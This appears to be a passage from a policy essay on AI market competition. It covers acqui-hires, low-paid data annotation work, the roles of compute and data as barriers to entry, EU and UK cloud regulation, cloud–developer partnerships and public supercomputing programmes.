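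These deals can reduce competition by breaking up a team that might have become a serious rival. How much competition is lost depends on the start-up's prospects. Inflection's investors had hoped for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but if it could no longer pay for the compute to keep up, Microsoft removed a competitor that was already failing. That case would also fit Srnicek's argument, because a lack of compute would have driven the team to a company that had plenty. The Federation of American Scientists warns that, in the longer term, investors may become less willing to fund start-ups if large companies keep taking the staff and leaving the company behind, because venture capital funds depend on a few very profitable sales.

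The large company does not fully control the engineers it gains, however, because they can resign. A data centre, by contrast, stays with its buyer until it wears out or goes out of date. Google made its deal with Character.AI mostly to bring back Noam Shazeer, a Character.AI founder and co-inventor of the design behind today's language models. According to Zhong, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

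### From the AI developer to the annotator

AI developers rarely employ annotators directly. They send the material and instructions to a contractor, which recruits workers, checks their output and returns the finished data. Graham and Ferrari open their book with one such workplace, in a rural Ugandan town a day's drive from the nearest international airport. In 2012, a foreign-owned company put a few computers into shipping containers there and ran them on generators. By 2017, the operation had moved to a large office where 300 people worked in shifts. Most were outlining everything in street-level photographs of North American suburbs, including cars, buildings and birds. They did not know what the client wanted the pictures for.

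Outlined images like these teach a vision system where one object ends and another begins. For a chatbot, an annotator may instead compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that model scores highly. Expert annotators write difficult problems with full solutions for the chatbot to learn from. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a system that learns to write autopsy reports, for which workers have to sort and annotate thousands of items.

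Contractors often keep engineers and annotators from learning about each other. Literary Hub's *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms* reports that clients usually insist on this secrecy, and that Meta asks workers at the contractor Sama to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google hired an outsourcing firm to do the annotation for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to interpret drone imagery. *Forces of Neural Production* (Ferrari, 2022) cites an executive who later admitted that the workers did not know they were working for Google or that the work was for the military.

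The best-known figure on pay comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation of the outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Data workers in richer countries also face low pay and insecurity. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the union's Google branch produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, describes American data workers with low wages, unpaid training, periods of waiting for tasks and no mental health protection, though some valued the flexibility. The union campaigns for these workers, so the respondents it chose may not represent data workers as a whole.

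Data Workers' Inquiry has annotators and other data workers investigate their own workplaces. Its 19 researchers work in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. They can document practices that an outsider would not see, but the group is too small to establish average pay.

A university degree does not necessarily bring better treatment. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026) covers a report that the contractor Scale AI closely monitors highly educated data workers in Europe. In Kenya, annotators have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). If the association can organise enough annotators, they will be harder to replace.

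### Whether annotation protects the leading firms

Evidence of bad conditions is a reason to protect workers, but it doesn't show that annotation keeps newcomers out of the market. Low wages may even make entry easier. Suppose 300 people each work 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour. Their wages total $1.2 million, and a contractor charging five times that would bill $6 million. The chips and other computing equipment for one large training campus cost nearly a thousand times as much as that bill. Simple annotation would be a barrier only if incumbents could keep rivals from hiring the contractors or the workers, and there are many of both. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) identifies bottlenecks mainly in chips and cloud computing.

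Expert annotation costs much more, and here capital can reasonably be said to buy good data. If the same money pays for both data and compute, as Muldoon and Wu suggest, the debate over which matters more becomes much less important.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Sina Finance (2026) reports that Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang is now both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. A company that wanted to deny its rivals a supply of data would normally seek control of the supplier, which Meta did not get. Wang's new job suggests that Meta was paying largely for him. Hutchinson counts the deal among those that take a start-up's talent without a formal takeover, and Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces Meta's superintelligence laboratory to Wang's conversations with Mark Zuckerberg.

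Later events also cast doubt on the idea that Meta had bought a data moat. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year after the deal, Meta was making its own engineers label data, which infuriated them. Scale has turned towards business and government customers. In December 2026 it laid off dozens of people from the team that refines models for leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Google, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Meta gained a large share of a data supplier and the services of its founder, but there is little sign that the deal cut rivals off from good data or met all of Meta's own data needs.

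The opposing view is that developers can replace annotators with compute. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason this way, with no human-written solutions in this stage of its training. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Developers can then use such a model's best answers to train other models.

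The same paper shows why human annotators were still needed. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the released model with cleaner examples, some of which annotators had edited. Automatic checking is also little help with legal opinions or medical reports, because no program can reliably identify the right answer. The engineers Meta drafted are evidence that a rich company with plenty of chips still needed human labels in mid-2026. Scale's layoffs could mean that laboratories now need fewer labels, but customers may equally have left because Meta owns almost half of Scale.

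Automatic checking, where it works, makes Srnicek's case stronger than it was in 2020. A newcomer that once paid a contractor for examples now needs chips to generate and test millions of attempts, and it probably rents them from a large cloud company. In law or medicine, a newcomer still needs experts, but it can hire them without owning a data centre.

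## What competition policy should target

Srnicek objected to open data because the largest firms would use it too, while everyone else would still depend on those firms' servers. Whether he was right depends on who receives the data and how hard cloud companies compete to rent out their servers.

### The case for sharing data

Andrea Nahles, then leader of Germany's Social Democrats, made the boldest proposal of the kind Srnicek was criticising. In the newspaper Handelsblatt in August 2018, she argued that a digital company holding more than a set market share for a certain time should have to share an anonymised, representative part of its data, so that newcomers could build rival products from it. The European Commission was more cautious in its 2020 strategy, considering compulsory access only in particular sectors where the market had failed. It also planned investment in shared European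 cloud infrastructure, so the strategy was less focused on data than Srnicek's quotation from it suggests.

EU law now requires data sharing in several cases, all narrower than what Nahles wanted. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. It requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for and click. Since September 2025, the Data Act has given users of connected products, such as cars and factory machines, the right to access the data those products generate and share it with another company. A separate law will open many health records to researchers and AI developers from 2029.

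The Data Act addresses part of Srnicek's concern by barring gatekeepers from receiving data under its sharing rules. But newcomers have to win over users one at a time, and they may not use the data to build a competing connected product. The health law raises the other part of his concern, the need for compute. Developers will have to work on the records inside approved secure computing environments, so access will be of little use if those environments are short of compute.

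### What free data is worth to an entrant

As a made-up example, suppose a newcomer can build a model worth 100. It pays 20 for data and 40 for compute and keeps 40, the least its founders and investors will accept. Then a new law makes the data free.

| | Cost of data | Cost of compute | Left for the entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Free data, one cloud supplier | 0 | 60 | 40 |
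| Free data, competing clouds | 0 | 40 | 60 |

A sole supplier knows that the entrant will still go ahead for 40, so it can raise its price by 20 and take the whole benefit. If several clouds compete and 40 covers their costs, any cloud that raises its price this way loses the customer.

Open data can help competition even when one company is the only supplier of computing power. Before the law, a firm with a model worth 90 would have been left with only 30, too little to start. Once the data is free, the supplier earns more by charging that firm 50 than by losing its business. The supplier takes most of the gain, but a new competitor enters the market.

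Open data is counter-productive only if it improves the largest firms' models so much that the entrant's model becomes less valuable. With competing clouds, the entrant ends up worse off only if its model's value falls from 100 to below 80. That could happen, but Srnicek gives no reason to expect so large a loss.

The real cloud market lies between the two cases. Amazon and Microsoft each have 30–40% of cloud services in Britain and Google has 5–10%, according to ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation*. Travers Smith's *Cloud services* reports an estimate by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, that customers could save more than £400 million a year if competition were more effective. The British market was worth about £9 billion in 2023, so the saving would be around 5%, far less than the 50% price rise in the example.

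On that evidence, an ordinary business would keep most of the value of free data. But AI chips are different while they are scarce. If every data centre is full, even ten competing clouds can raise their prices, because none has spare machines to offer the others' customers.

### Making it easier to leave a cloud

If the value of open data depends on competition among clouds, regulators can try to increase that competition directly. In July 2025, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how each company treats its customers.

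The regulator's board decided in March 2026 not to open those cases for now. The CMA welcomed voluntary steps by both companies on interoperability and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. It opened a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes asks whether the regulator is under-using its new powers. The firm also notes the earlier finding that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google materially more for key software, which disadvantages rival clouds however easy it is to move data.

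Kip Meek, who chaired the original inquiry, defended the decision in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, saying that voluntary changes reduce the risk that a remedy has unintended consequences. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, replied that such commitments are hard to enforce. The regulator has since moved slightly towards the critics' position. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it said in October that further action was possible to improve customers' choice, and it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software.

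In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission takes the preliminary view that both services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the usual numerical thresholds. It cites their entrenched customers, high switching costs and heavy investment. It adds that customers now often choose a cloud for its AI tools and partnerships, and that the two companies keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems.

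This last finding is evidence for the link from customers back to compute, which is missing from Srnicek's cycle. But the investigations leave out Google, even though it has its own leading model.

Designation would limit how far Amazon and Microsoft can favour their own products and would require them to work with rival services and let customers move their data. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reports that the companies would have six months to comply and could face fines of up to 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, reports that the Commission had not announced the designation by early December, though unnamed sources still expected it.

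Amazon objects that the Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. It has a point about switching, since the Data Act bans switching charges from 12 January 2027, but the Act does much less about suppliers that favour their own AI products. The Commission is unsure whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services and has a third inquiry under way on that question. The inquiry should take 18 months, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

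Egress fees are mostly a side issue for AI developers. Moving 100 terabytes of training data out of Amazon's cloud costs roughly $8,000 at list prices, which is trivial compared with a training run that costs millions. A developer short of chips needs another supplier with chips to spare, and rules that make switching easier don't create one. Rules against self-preferencing could matter more if regulators used them to stop a cloud company from putting its own models ahead of a customer's when machines are scarce, but nobody has yet tested the DMA on that problem.

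### Partnerships between clouds and AI developers

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, instead looked at the contracts. Their January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain compute and engineers, and more expensive for the developers in them to change clouds.

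They also warned that a cloud company could gain sensitive technical and business information that its competitors cannot get. A contract might therefore give the cloud company methods that researchers would otherwise bring with them when they change laboratories. If it also builds models, it could use what it learns against its partner.

In its report, the FTC accused no one of breaking the law and imposed no duties. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of it. In Britain, the CMA reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and found no grounds to investigate any of them. In March 2025, for example, it decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Because the CMA was deciding only whether merger law applied, it did not rule on whether the terms of the deals harm competition.

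Banning these partnerships would have been a mistake, because they helped pay for the two strongest challengers to Google. Regulators could instead allow the investment and prohibit particular terms, such as requiring exclusive supply or letting the cloud company share a partner's secrets with its own model builders. Cloud companies might then invest less or ask for a larger share of revenue. A developer with other funding could refuse such a deal, but a new one might have to accept it.

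### Public compute

Governments can also supply compute themselves. Shearer and Davies consider this a promising way to bring more kinds of organisation into AI, and the United States, Britain and the EU all have programmes:

- The American National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government machines and on services donated by companies, including $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft.
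- Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025. The government aims to expand its public research compute twentyfold by 2030.
- The EU is setting up "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. It also plans a few much larger sites with about 100,000 chips each.

How much these programmes reduce dependence depends on what the state buys. A researcher with Microsoft credits still works in Microsoft's data centres and learns Microsoft's tools, so the donation may work as advertising. A state that owns its machine decides who uses it and at what price, and users don't have to rely on a data centre run by a competitor. But the state still has to buy the chips. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a large training campus, so at Nvidia's reported margin of 75%, as much as half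 of the public money could end up as Nvidia's gross profit. Public ownership frees users from the large cloud companies but not from Nvidia, unless the state chooses other chips. Cambridge's public supercomputer, for example, uses Intel's.

Isambard-AI is also limited by its size. It draws about 5 megawatts, while the Google systems that Anthropic is leasing need more than a gigawatt, at least 200 times as much. A machine of its size is useful to universities and to firms building specialised models, but it won't produce a challenger at the frontier. Shearer and Davies accept this for Britain and recommend waiting to see which innovations prove valuable, then reproducing them cheaply.

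The AI Now Institute says technology companies clearly benefit when governments pay for "public-interest AI", while the benefit to everyone else is unclear. Shearer and Davies see the same problem in Britain's plans, since a subsidised start-up may sell itself to Google, as DeepMind did. They would give priority to small organisations, independent researchers, public bodies and nonprofits. In return for using public infrastructure, companies might have to give the state an ownership stake, share their private datasets or publish their models. Some start-ups would refuse, but those that take money from Amazon or Google already give up shares.

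Governments also influence the market as customers. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reports that smaller cloud providers see public procurement as a barrier, and that some say contracts were not fairly put out to tender. A government that builds a public supercomputer but gives most of its ordinary cloud business to Amazon and Microsoft undermines its own effort to reduce their dominance.

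### Common ownership

At least before 2020, Srnicek favoured a more radical approach than any of these measures. In a Guardian article of August 2017, he argued that governments should nationalise Google, Facebook and Amazon, as they had taken over railways and utilities. *Platform Capitalism* also calls for public platforms that people own and control. "Data, Compute, Labour" doesn't repeat the demand or propose any other detailed remedy, so readers have had to work out remedies from its diagnosis.

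*Dismantling AI capitalism*, by Pieter Verdegem of the University of Westminster, cites Srnicek for the claim that the owners of AI infrastructure collect rent from smaller companies. Verdegem compares AI to electricity, a technology so widely used that society should have a say in how it is run. He proposes public investment in compute and more money for universities so that they can keep their researchers. For data, he suggests trusts, in which a third party controls people's data and allows its use only for agreed purposes. Communities would own and govern the resulting systems together.

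Pavel (2022) makes a milder version of this argument in *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power*, a report from the programme that commissioned Srnicek's essay. Pavel agrees that data alone cannot explain the power of the large platforms. The report recommends interoperable infrastructure, new non-commercial institutions and public participation in technology policy.

Verdegem's full programme remains a proposal, and its main difficulty is cost. A public owner would have to match what the large cloud companies spend or accept a smaller system. It would also have to decide who gets scarce chips, and it might favour national champions just as a cloud company favours its own products.

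Verdegem prefers common ownership to breaking up the large companies, because a social network is useful only if it connects everyone. That is a good reason not to split Facebook's users between several networks, but it doesn't apply to cloud computing. If Amazon had to separate its data centres from its model-building business, no users would be cut off from each other, and the new cloud company would have no models of its own to favour. Google would lose more from such a separation, because it designs its chips and models to work together.

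### Leaving it to new entrants

Some writers trust competitors more than regulators. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer's observation that established AI firms often help write the rules meant to restrain them. Lawmakers lack expertise and turn to these firms for advice, and the resulting safeguards can keep newcomers out. The article also acknowledges that entry is difficult because control of compute and data is concentrated and switching costs are high.

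This is a serious objection to rules that every developer must follow, because a large company can spread compliance costs over far more sales. It is weaker against the DMA, whose duties apply only to designated gatekeepers.

New companies have already changed the model market, though they relied on the cloud companies' money. Newcomers such as CoreWeave have changed the cloud market less. If the three largest cloud companies' combined share keeps falling at the past year's rate, it will take more than five years to fall to half of the market.
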